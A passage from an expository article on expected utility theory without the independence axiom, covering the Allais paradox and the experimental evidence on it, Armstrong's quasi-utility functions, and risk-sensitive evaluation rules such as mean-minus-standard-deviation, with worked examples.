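# Expected utility without the independence axiom: quasi-utility functions and how agents with them behave

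## Lotteries, the four axioms and what independence does

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and prefers the option with the highest total. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from four axioms about preference. Critics have challenged all four, but mostly independence, and economists and philosophers have since developed many theories of agents that do without it. In the LessWrong post *In conclusion* (2009), Stuart Armstrong named a broad class of these agents, those with quasi-utility functions. Such an agent has an underlying utility function but also cares about the shape of the probability distribution, for example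 its spread.

### Lotteries, mixtures and sums

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) gives the example of a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100, a 20% chance of paying $200 and a 30% chance of paying $300. Strictly speaking, a monetary outcome is the agent's total wealth after the draw, not just the prize, though most examples leave out the rest of the agent's wealth.

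Lotteries can be combined in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a mixture of A and B, written pA + (1 − p)B, the agent faces A with probability p and B otherwise. In a sum, the agent plays both and collects both payoffs. Let A be a coin toss that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, and let B be a toss of a second coin on the same terms. The even mixture of A and B pays 10 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise, so it is the same lottery as A. The sum pays 20 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4, so its mean is twice that of A.

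Mixtures and sums of lotteries are easy to confuse because both can be written with a plus sign. Readers of Armstrong's first post on the subject could not tell which one "A + B" meant. In the second post, *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), Armstrong writes mixtures when stating the axioms, then announces a change of convention before adding lotteries. The independence axiom is about mixtures. It is unrelated to statistical independence, which means that the result of one gamble gives no information about the result of another, as with the two coins.

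### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. The axioms below are the versions given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: the comparisons form a consistent order. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
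- Continuity: a lottery that ranks between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of them. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. For all A, B and C and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

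People usually defend independence by imagining a biased coin that decides whether the agent gets C or its choice of A or B. If the agent gets C, the choice between A and B made no difference. If it doesn't, it gets A or B, just as if C had never been on offer. So, they argue, C should not affect the choice. Someone who rejects the axiom can answer that the agent chooses before the coin lands, when it faces the whole distribution, including C. If C is a large, safe payoff, a person might reasonably take more risk in choosing between A and B.

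Theories that give up independence generally keep the first three axioms, which Armstrong calls "very solid". That slightly overstates the case for them, for reasons separate from independence. Completeness is doubtful if an agent cannot compare some goods, and continuity fails if an outcome has infinite value, such as the eternal life in Pascal's wager.

### Why independence makes preferences linear

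Any lottery over three outcomes, a worst, a middle and a best, can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The horizontal axis is the probability of the worst outcome and the vertical axis is the probability of the best. The middle outcome has the remaining probability. The corner at the origin therefore gives the middle outcome for certain, the lower right corner the worst, and the top corner the best. Moving up or to the left improves the lottery. Every mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight segment between them.

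Now join up the lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Suppose A ∼ B. By independence, mixing each of them with B gives pA + (1 − p)B ∼ B, so every point on the segment from A to B is as good as its ends, and the indifference curve is a straight line. Next mix A and B with some third lottery C. The two new points are again equally good, and the segment between them is a copy of AB, shrunk by the factor p and moved towards C. It has the same slope. Since C could be anywhere, all the indifference lines in the triangle are parallel. If the utilities of the three outcomes are u(worst), u(middle) and u(best), their common slope is

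(u(middle) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(middle)),

and steeper lines mean more caution, since the agent then wants a larger chance of the best outcome in return for each added chance of the worst.

When preferences are linear in probabilities, moving one percentage point of probability from the worst outcome to the best is worth the same to the agent whether it raises the chance of the best outcome from 0 to 1%, from 50 to 51% or from 99 to 100%. Without independence, this isn't guaranteed. The HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* explains that in the theory the economist Mark Machina published in 1982, the agent's preferences still satisfy the ordering and continuity axioms but need not satisfy independence, so the indifference lines may bend.

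Much the same steps prove the expected-utility theorem for any finite number of outcomes. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst, and suppose the agent prefers b to w.

1. Among mixtures of b and w, the agent prefers the one with the larger chance of b. Two such mixtures agree except for a slice of probability that goes to b in one and to w in the other, so independence settles the matter.
2. By continuity, every outcome x is exactly as good as some mixture of b and w. Let u(x) be the chance of b in that mixture. Step 1 ensures that there is only one such number.
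3. In any lottery, replace each outcome x by its equivalent mixture. Independence guarantees that no replacement changes how good the lottery is. What remains is a lottery over b and w alone, in which the chance of b is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all the outcomes.
4. By step 1 and transitivity, the agent ranks lotteries by that sum, which is their expected utility.

If the middle outcome is as good as a 90% chance of the best, its utility is 0.9. A lottery that gives the middle outcome with probability 0.5, the best with 0.3 and the worst with 0.2 is then as good as a 75% chance of the best, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.75. The choice of 0 and 1 as the ends of the scale is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but the agent's preferences determine everything else about u.

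Without independence, the first and third steps fail, but the agent still has a ranking, and numbers can still represent it. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay that compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, credits this to a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu. The essay slightly oversimplifies, because Debreu's theorem needs more than the continuity axiom above. Small changes to the probabilities, in any direction, must never produce a sudden jump in the ranking. Given that, there is a continuous function V such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when V(A) is larger than V(B). V need not be an average of utilities. Suppose, for example, that V is the mean utility minus half the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). Utility 0 for sure then scores 0, and utility 1 for sure scores 1. An even mixture of the two has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so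 it scores 0.25, whereas an average would give 0.5.

### Two reasons to turn down a gamble

Caution alone can be explained without any of this. In an example Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738, a ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. It makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but not for a pauper. The companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, uses the example to show that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the more of it one has, the less each further ducat is worth. Utility is then a concave function of money, one that rises ever more slowly. An expected-utility maximiser with a concave function prefers a sure sum to any gamble with the same average payout, so it is risk-averse about money while satisfying all four axioms.

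The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues a bet with an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, which has a mean of 50 dollars and a standard deviation of 150. One of them refused it but was willing to take a hundred such bets. Samuelson's bet has been a common example in arguments about risk ever since.

A concave utility function can account for the refusal, but for people of ordinary means it has to curve so sharply that it implies absurd choices about larger sums. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth W, for example, the bet is worth taking when (W + 200)(W − 100) is greater than W², that is, when W is above 200, so only an agent with less than $200 should refuse. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result about this problem in 2000. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, an expected-utility maximiser who at every level of wealth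 rejects an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

Now suppose the 200 and the 100 are amounts of utility, which already account for any diminishing value. An expected-utility maximiser must accept, because the expected utility is 50 and refusing yields 0. An agent that still refuses must be objecting to the spread itself, and making the utility function more concave can't represent that objection.

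The encyclopedia illustrates the two attitudes with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys the second and third cups as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for the chance of something very valuable. Both prefer one cup for sure to a coin flip between none and two. An expected-utility theorist has to describe both with a utility function that flattens after the first cup, which seems wrong about how much the second drinker likes coffee. But this one preference doesn't refute the theory, because a concave utility function fits what both drinkers choose. Only a more carefully designed set of choices can produce a pattern that no utility function fits.

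### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published such a set in 1953, with two decisions, each between a safer and a riskier lottery. The amounts were in francs, but later writers usually put them in dollars.

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 2A | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The usual answers are 1A in the first decision and 2B in the second. If the agent maximises expected utility, with u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the three outcomes, choosing 1A over 1B means that

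u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), and so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing 2B over 2A means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two results contradict each other for any utility function, no matter how concave it is or how low a utility it assigns to ending up with nothing.

The usual answers violate independence. Let X be $1 million for sure, and let Y be a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Then 1A gives an 11% chance of X and an 89% chance of $1 million, and 1B is the same with Y in place of X. 2A and 2B also give an 11% chance of X and Y respectively, but the other 89% pays nothing. By independence, both decisions depend only on whether the agent prefers X to Y, so the answers should match. In the triangle, the lines from 1A to 1B and from 2A to 2B both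 have a slope of 10. The usual answers require indifference lines steeper than that near the sure million and flatter than that near the corner where the agent probably gets nothing, which is impossible if the indifference lines are parallel.

People disagree about whether these answers are an error. The economist Jacob Marschak and the statistician Leonard Savage thought that people would correct them once someone pointed out the contradiction. According to the HET Website, experiments that took this criticism into account still cast doubt on that defence. Others save the theory by describing the outcomes more finely. Ending with nothing in 1B brings regret at having passed up a sure million, so it is a worse outcome than ending with nothing in 2B. But without some limit on what counts as a different outcome, this approach could excuse any choices at all. *On The Independence Axiom* defends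 the answers as they stand. Whichever option the agent picks, the 89% chance yields a million in the first decision and nothing in the second, so an agent who looks at its total exposure has a reason to treat the decisions differently. This position is coherent, but it will persuade only people who already doubt the argument about branches.

### How robust the pattern is

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 8,947 observations from 81 experiments in 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". Textbooks had treated it as a settled fact about people for decades. The usual pattern was present in 38 of the experiments (46.9%) and absent in 27 (33.3%). In the other 16 (19.8%) the pattern was reversed, with more people choosing the risky lottery first and the safe one second than the other way round.

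The usual pattern was more likely when the payoffs were large and hypothetical, when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when subjects saw plain probabilities instead of a multi-stage lottery. Reversals came mostly from designs where the risky option split its probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes, whereas Allais had split it ten to one. A draft of the review by Blavatskyy and colleagues, which counted 83 experiments, reports a wide range of results. About 59% of the subjects in a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the Allais answers. In a later laboratory experiment with small hypothetical sums, only 4 of 79 subjects violated expected utility in either direction.

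Allais also devised a second test, the common-ratio effect, which has held up somewhat better. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people choose $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so these choices also violate independence. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) found the effect in 85 of 143 designs (59.4%), no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15.

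All such counts are hard to interpret because people choose somewhat erratically. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so random mistakes are more likely in the second pair. A group of expected-utility maximisers who prefer the safe option could therefore produce the effect by mistake. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 participants to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of the Allais kind. In one reply, *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students make each choice eleven times and used response times to separate preference from noise. In both of Allais's tests, they found frequent reversals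 that noise could not explain.

The most recent work suggests that each camp had seen only part of the evidence. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested 2,102 participants on 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both of Allais's effects at probabilities close to the classic ones. Over much of the remaining range, the effect in the table above was clearly reversed, and people tended to prefer a mixture of a sure sum and a gamble to either one alone, which independence also rules out. So people do violate the axiom, but not in one consistent direction.

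In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) used a stricter standard for the common-ratio effect, requiring a majority to choose the safe option in the first pair and a majority to choose the risky option in the second. By that standard, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the effect and 7% show its reverse. They also simulated an agent who violates independence by following prospect theory, which distorts probabilities before weighing outcomes by them. Across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, the agent's choices reversed in 383. In the other 3,262, nearly 90%, its two choices were consistent with expected utility.

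## What a quasi-utility function is, and where its utility comes from

Armstrong defines a quasi-utility function, in a parenthesis in *In conclusion*, as an underlying utility function plus a concern for the shape of the distribution. He gives no formula, but one is easy to supply. Let U assign a number to every outcome. A lottery L then produces a distribution of U, which gives the probability of each level of utility. An evaluation rule V turns that distribution into a single number, and the agent prefers L to another lottery M exactly when V gives L the higher number. If V is scaled so that a guaranteed utility of x scores x, a lottery's score is its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed utility that the agent finds exactly as good.

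Expected utility is the case where V is the mean. Another case is the mean minus half the standard deviation, which gives an even chance of utility 0 or 10 a score of 2.5. Adding 2 to the worse result raises the score to 4, because the spread shrinks, while adding 2 to the better result raises it only to 3. The mean rises by 1 either way, so an expected-utility maximiser would not care which result improved. Under expected utility, a fixed gain in utility in one state of the world adds the same value whatever the agent gets in that state or in any other. The philosopher Lara Buchak calls this feature global neutrality, as Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*.

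Two distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes. A reader of Armstrong's posts gave the example of an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The exponential never falls below zero, but the normal does about 16% of the time, so an agent who dislikes losses will probably not value the two equally.

Economists study the same agents under the heading of non-expected utility, and Armstrong's term is rarely used outside his own posts. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, finds the idea already in Allais's 1953 article, which argued that an agent should not judge the chances in a lottery in isolation, because they can complement one another. Mongin thinks this gives a genuine reason for the Allais choices but does not make them rationally required. An agent can be consistent with or without such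 an attitude, just as it can be consistent with or without a concave utility function.

### Utility without the axiom that produced it

The standard theory derives an outcome's utility from the mixture of the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good as that outcome. This method gives consistent results only if the agent satisfies independence.

Without the independence axiom, the standard method of measuring utilities can give inconsistent and incorrect results. Suppose an agent has utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for four outcomes and ranks lotteries by the mean minus half the standard deviation. An observer who doesn't know this uses the standard method. The agent is indifferent between the outcome worth 0.5 and a lottery with a 72% chance of the best outcome and a 28% chance of the worst, so the observer records 0.72. For the outcome worth 0.75, the observer gets 0.90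 by comparing it with mixtures of the best and worst outcomes, but 0.92 by comparing it with mixtures of the best outcome and the one recorded at 0.72. The two results would always agree for an expected-utility maximiser, but here they differ and neither matches the agent's actual utility of 0.75.

In the comments on *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, one reader asked why there should be a utility function given only the other three axioms, since a decision-maker need not be maximising anything. Another granted that preferences loosely tied to those of an expectation maximiser might match them in some limit, but saw no reason to expect the tie. Armstrong answered that the result concerned the "expected" part of expected utility, not the "utility" part. But he conceded that he had to "decree a utility function ahead of time" and edited the post to say so, thanking Peter de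 Blanc and Nick Hay.

A theory about narrow distributions needs U first, because whether a distribution is narrow depends on U. The post's own example shows this. A 99.999% chance of £1 looks almost the same as £1 for sure. If £1 has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0, the lottery's standard deviation is about 0.003. If getting nothing instead has utility minus ten billion, the standard deviation is about 32 million.

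If V can be any rule at all, choices between lotteries determine only how U orders the outcomes. We can replace U by its cube, and V by a rule that first takes cube roots and then applies V. The new pair produces the same choices, so we cannot tell from the choices which of the two functions is the underlying utility. For U to mean more than this order, either U must be defined independently of the choices or V must belong to some restricted family of rules.

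### Units and zeros

Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, an evaluation rule can go wrong when someone changes it. Write μ for the mean utility of a lottery, σ for its standard deviation and k for the weight the agent puts on spread. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by a, but the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, by a². The two obvious penalties for spread then become

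aμ − k(aσ) = a(μ − kσ)

aμ − k(a²σ²) = a(μ − (ka)σ²).

Changing the unit multiplies every score by the same factor if we use the standard deviation, so the ranking stays the same. But if we use the variance, the change effectively replaces k with ka, so the choice of unit alone can make the agent more or less cautious.

An agent can use a penalty on variance, but the value of k is meaningful only relative to a chosen unit of utility. If Samuelson's bet is in units of utility and k is 0.001, the mean is 50 and the variance is 22,500, so the bet scores 27.5 under the variance rule and the agent accepts. If the same utilities are expressed in units a hundred times smaller, the bet wins 20,000 or loses 10,000. The mean is then 5,000, the variance is 225 million and the score is −220,000, so the agent refuses. To keep its original preferences, it would have to divide k by 100. Armstrong gave a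 similar warning when a reader suggested other measures of shape. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, has no unit, so an agent that wants to add it to the mean should first multiply it by the standard deviation.

The choice of zero causes less trouble for these rules, because adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to every score. But it matters for Armstrong's theorem about many independent gambles, which relies on a condition that compares the standard deviation with the mean. Samuelson's bet has a standard deviation three times its mean. Moving the zero down by 950 units raises the mean to 1,000, and the same standard deviation is then only 15% of the mean. One reader objected that anyone could inflate the standard deviation at will by redefining U. Changing the unit doesn't affect the comparison, because it inflates the mean by the same factor, but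 changing the zero does.

### Where the underlying utility could come from

Bernoulli took utility to be what money is worth to its owner, whether or not a gamble is involved, so he did not face this problem. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, describes how that view became less accepted. Economists in the early twentieth century doubted that anything beyond the order of a person's preferences was meaningful, and from the 1950s most theorists held that a utility function derived from gambles applies only to gambles. Savage called the riskless notion "almost obsolete". Wakker wants to revive it, and compares utility with mass, which became central to physics only when different ways of measuring it in different contexts gave the same answer. He thinks Allais may have been the first to argue explicitly that the utility used for risky choices should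 have a meaning independent of risk.

One candidate is strength of preference under certainty. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, describe an ideal way to measure it. Imagine a second good, y, such that the agent ranks sure bundles of money m and the good by f(m) + y. How much of the good the agent would give up for one more dollar then measures what the dollar is worth to it, and no gamble is involved. Alaoui and Penta also require that the amount of y the agent owns never affects its ranking of money gambles. They prove that if such an agent satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it maximises the expectation of g(f(m)), where g is either a straight line or the exponential curve

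g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α.

Here f represents how the agent values money and α represents the agent's attitude to pure risk, so two people who value money identically can still accept different gambles if their α differs.

This result complicates Armstrong's definition, because an agent can have a quasi-utility function without breaking the independence axiom. Suppose the payoffs of Samuelson's bet are in units of f. An agent with α above about 0.0048 refuses the bet even though its mean is 50, so the agent cares about the spread of its underlying utility. It still satisfies independence, because it maximises the expectation of g(f). The usual claim that an expected-utility maximiser must accept any bet with a positive mean in utility is true of g(f), not of f. An agent breaks the axiom only if no transformation of U turns its evaluation rule into an expectation, as with the agent whose outcome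 came out at both 0.90 and 0.92.

The ideal good is a thought experiment. Alaoui and Penta discuss real goods that might replace it, but a replacement must come close to meeting both conditions, and the value of most things people can buy depends on how much money they have left.

U could also come from ethics. Someone who judges actions by how good their results are may believe that saving 200 lives is twice as good as saving 100 before asking how much risk to take with lives. U then measures goodness, and V represents the person's attitude to gambling with it. This measure cannot simply be the utility that the standard theory derives from gambles. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Wakker quotes, denied that those numbers represent any intrinsic amount of good in an outcome. Counting lives gives a clear unit and zero, but when outcomes differ in other ways, someone has to judge how much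 better one is than another, and people disagree about that even when nothing is uncertain.

Wakker's own method goes back to choices between lotteries, but replaces independence with a weaker condition. It applies to rank-dependent rules, which weight each improvement over the worst outcome by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose two lotteries each have a high, a middle and a low prize, with the same three probabilities. The first pays 60, 50 or 31, the second pays 61, 51 or 30, and the agent prefers the first. An extra 1 on the low prize must then be worth more to the agent than an extra 1 on both the high and middle prizes together. Now suppose the low prizes rise to 41 and 40, and the agent switches to the second lottery. The extra 1 on the low prize is now worth less than those same two gains, so the step from 40 to 41 adds less utility than the step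 from 30 to 31.

Attitude to risk cannot explain the switch, because under a rank-dependent rule the weight on each prize depends only on the probabilities and the order of the prizes, and neither has changed. With enough comparisons of this kind, an observer can build a scale of equal steps in utility. Wakker proves that, given conditions on ordering, dominance and continuity, an agent follows a rank-dependent rule exactly when these comparisons never contradict one another. The agent's utility function is then unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as in the standard theory, and r is unique too. Buchak has a comparable theorem. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*, the theorem links probabilities, utilities and a risk function to preferences, which are easier to observe.

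This is the best answer to Armstrong's critics, since it needs neither introspection nor ethics, but it works only within the rank-dependent family. If an agent instead values a gamble at its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation, changing the low prize also changes how much the other two prizes add to the standard deviation, so their contributions no longer cancel. The theorem also doesn't prove that the recovered function measures strength of preference. Wakker argues for treating it as such a measure because a single notion of utility for all purposes would be worth having.

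### Writing the taste for risk into the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can object that none of this is necessary, because the finer description of outcomes that included regret in the Allais choices can be extended to risk in general. Winning a prize in a risky gamble is then a different outcome from receiving it for sure, and the ordinary theory can give the two outcomes different utilities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applied this to Buchak's rank-dependent rule in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). Suppose r(p) = p² and the agent faces an even chance of utility 0 or 10, which the rule values at 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. On Buchak's reading, the prize has a utility of 10 and a weight of 0.25. On the alternative reading, the prize won in this gamble has a utility of only 5 and its weight is the true probability, 0.5. This also gives 2.5, and it makes the agent an expected-utility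 maximiser.

The rewriting worries its critics because it always works. The same prize now has a utility of 10 when it is certain, 5 when it depends on a coin toss and 1 when its probability is 10%, so you can no longer predict its utility in one lottery from its utility in another unless you already know r. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero". The independence axiom also becomes difficult to apply, because it concerns mixing lotteries freely, and nobody can receive for certain a prize whose description includes having won it on a coin toss.

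Philosophers have proposed limits on redescription. John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and James Dreier only if the agent actually has such a preference. Dreier argues that an observer can always invent a preference that would make a choice consistent, but the choice may have been a real violation by someone who never had that preference. Baccelli and Mongin think Dreier's limit is the better of the two but doubt that either is enough. Their main example is the redescription that uses regret to account for the Allais choices. It assigns regret to the person who gambles and ends with nothing, but none to the person who takes the sure million and then learns that the gamble would have paid five million. It also preserves independence only by making the lotteries no longer share an outcome, so the axiom no longer applies to them and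 does not explain the choices. Using fully developed theories of regret and disappointment, Baccelli and Mongin could keep the axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both.

The strategy still has supporters. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, report that Richard Bradley's 2017 book largely endorses it. Wolfgang Schwarz, replying to their criticism in 2022, would keep the simple expectation rule and restrict the utility function instead, though he accepts that this may be less convenient for some purposes. The choice does seem to be a matter of convenience. Moving r from the evaluation rule into the utility function doesn't change what the agent chooses, so an agent redescribed as an expected-utility maximiser is no more willing to take Samuelson's bet. Anyone predicting its choices needs to know r in either case.

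### Three ways to resemble an expected-utility maximiser

An agent without the independence axiom may still act much like one that satisfies it, but people mean different things by this. Some mean that, near a given distribution, the agent maximises the expectation of some utility function. Machina (1982) showed in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* that the main tools of expected utility theory need only smooth preferences, which change gradually as the probabilities change. The agent then judges small changes to its prospects almost as if it had an ordinary utility function, called the local utility function. As Bardsley (1993) notes in *Local utility functions*, large changes in risk can call for a different function, and none of these functions has to be U.

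Armstrong's theorem is about maximising the mean of U itself. This is more demanding, because U is fixed in advance and the agent cannot be averse to spread in U.

The remaining sense concerns trade. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* examines cases where an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. An agent that never pays in this way is consistent in the way an expected-utility maximiser is, whatever it values. Armstrong's *Money pumping* argues that agents are vulnerable to this only to the extent that they depart from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

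An agent can maximise expected utility without maximising the expectation of its underlying utility. Alaoui and Penta's agent with an exponential g maximises the expectation of a single utility function everywhere, and no one can pump it for money. But when α is 0.01, it would give up about 36 units of underlying utility to avoid playing Samuelson's bet once, and about 3,550 to avoid playing it a hundred times.

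## The main evaluation rules, compared on the same gambles

A few test gambles show most of the differences between the many evaluation rules that economists and philosophers have proposed. One is Samuelson's bet, now read as an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 100 units of underlying utility. For the Allais choices, the usual utilities, which Buchak uses in *Risk and Rationality*, are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities chooses 1B, which scores 1.09 against 1 for the sure million, and 2B, which scores 0.20 against 0.11 for 2A.

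The last gamble tests whether a rule respects stochastic dominance. It is a free ticket with a 1% chance of paying 100 and a 99% chance of paying nothing. Lottery A dominates lottery B if A gives at least as high a chance as B of reaching every level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The ticket dominates having no ticket because it might leave the agent better off and can't leave it worse off, so caution is no reason to turn it down. Expected utility always respects dominance, but some rules that give up independence do not.

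### Subtracting a penalty for spread

The simplest rule for an agent that dislikes spread subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean:

V = μ − kσ.

Armstrong's example sets k at one half, which gives Samuelson's bet a score of 50 − 75 = −25, so the agent refuses it. Allais proposed a more elaborate rule of this type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent adds to the expected utility a term that depends on the standard deviation and the skewness, so a gamble's riskiness is good or bad in itself, and the agent trades it off against the mean.

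In the Allais choices, 1B has a standard deviation of about 0.319, 2A of 0.313 and 2B of 0.6. With k = 0.3, the sure million scores 1 and 1B scores 0.994, while 2B scores 0.020 and 2A scores 0.016, so the agent chooses the sure million and 2B, which is the Allais pattern. With k = 0.5, the agent takes the safer option both times. The pattern appears only when k is between about 0.282 and 0.313. Refusing Samuelson's bet takes a k above one third, so with these utilities no value of k produces both the Allais pattern and that refusal.

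The free ticket reveals a worse problem. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 9.95, so at k = 0.5 it scores about −4, and the agent refuses a gift. Making the prize bigger doesn't help. A chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, scores

x(p − k√(p(1 − p))),

which is negative whenever p is below k²/(1 + k²). For k = 0.5 the threshold is 20%. The agent would pay to avoid a 19% chance of any prize at all, and it is indifferent between nothing, a 20% chance of 100 and a 20% chance of 1,000. A smaller k lowers the threshold, to about 8% at k = 0.3, but every positive k has one.

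The insurance theorist Karl Borch made a more general argument of this kind in 1969. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 with equal chances, so its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 15. Ticket B pays 45 or −5 with equal chances, so its mean is 20 and its standard deviation is 25. If an agent looks only at the mean and standard deviation and finds these two combinations equally good, as the rule above does when k = 1, it must be indifferent between the tickets. But B pays the same as A when it loses and 20 more when it wins. Borch showed how to construct such a pair for any two combinations with different means and standard deviations, and he concluded that indifference curves for mean and spread cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far, because the argument shows only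 that nobody can sensibly be indifferent between *all* lotteries with those means and standard deviations. Some of those lotteries might still be equally good.

A close relative of the rule subtracts a multiple of the variance:

V = μ − kσ².

Finance has used means and variances to compare investments since Harry Markowitz's work in the 1950s. Borch's objection has had little effect on that practice. This is partly excusable, because if every available investment has a normally distributed return, one dominates another only when it has a higher mean and the same spread, and both rules rank such pairs correctly. But they can misrank lopsided gambles such as the free ticket.

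With k = 1/300, the variance rule also gives Samuelson's bet −25. An agent who follows it accepts the free ticket, which scores 0.67, but refuses a free 1% chance of 1,000, which scores −23. The size of the prize matters here, since at this k the agent refuses a free 1% chance of anything above about 303. One attraction of the rule is that the score of a sum of statistically independent gambles is the sum of their scores, because their variances add up. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) derives the rule from three simple conditions, one of which is that spreading a gamble's outcomes around the same mean never improves it. It also proves that, among rules that give a finite score to every gamble whose mean, variance and higher moments are all finite, only the mean both respects dominance and adds up over independent gambles. The variance rule adds up in this way, so it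 must violate dominance for some gambles.

The variance rule is also close to an expectation. If an agent maximises the expectation of x − kx², its score is

μ − kσ² − kμ²,

so only the last term separates it from the variance rule. This agent satisfies independence, and Johnstone and Lindley report that quadratic utility is the only kind for which an expected-utility maximiser needs to know just the mean and variance of every lottery. But x − kx² peaks at 1/(2k) and then falls, so beyond that point the agent prefers less to more. Keeping independence doesn't help if utility itself turns downwards.

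In the Allais choices, the variance rule gets the direction wrong. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Moving from the safer option to the riskier one raises the mean of the squares by 0.29 in both decisions. In the first, the square of the mean rises from 1 to 1.188, so the variance rises by only 0.102. In the second, the square of the mean hardly changes, and the variance rises by 0.262. The rule therefore penalizes the riskier option more when the agent will probably get nothing anyway. For k between 0.34 and 0.88, the agent takes the riskier option in the first decision and the safer one in the second, the reverse of what Allais expected.

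A rule can penalize spread without violating dominance. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) gives axioms for rules that do this by combining the mean with a measure of deviation, and notes that neither the standard deviation nor the variance qualifies as that measure. Half the average gap between two independent draws from the same lottery does qualify. Subtracting it from the mean gives a rule that philosophers usually derive in a different way.

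### Weighting improvements by their probability

Expected utility transforms outcomes before averaging them. The obvious way to transform probabilities as well is to replace each probability p with some w(p) and add up w(p)u(x), but Wakker argues in *Transforming Probabilities Without Violating Stochastic Dominance* that this goes wrong. For example, if w(p) = p², a utility of 1 for sure scores 1, but an even chance of 1 or 1.01 scores 0.25 + 0.2525, or about 0.50, even though it is never worse. This happens because splitting one outcome into two nearly identical ones halves the total weight. The original 1979 version of prospect theory had a defect of this kind, as Honda and Sun (2024) point out in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*.

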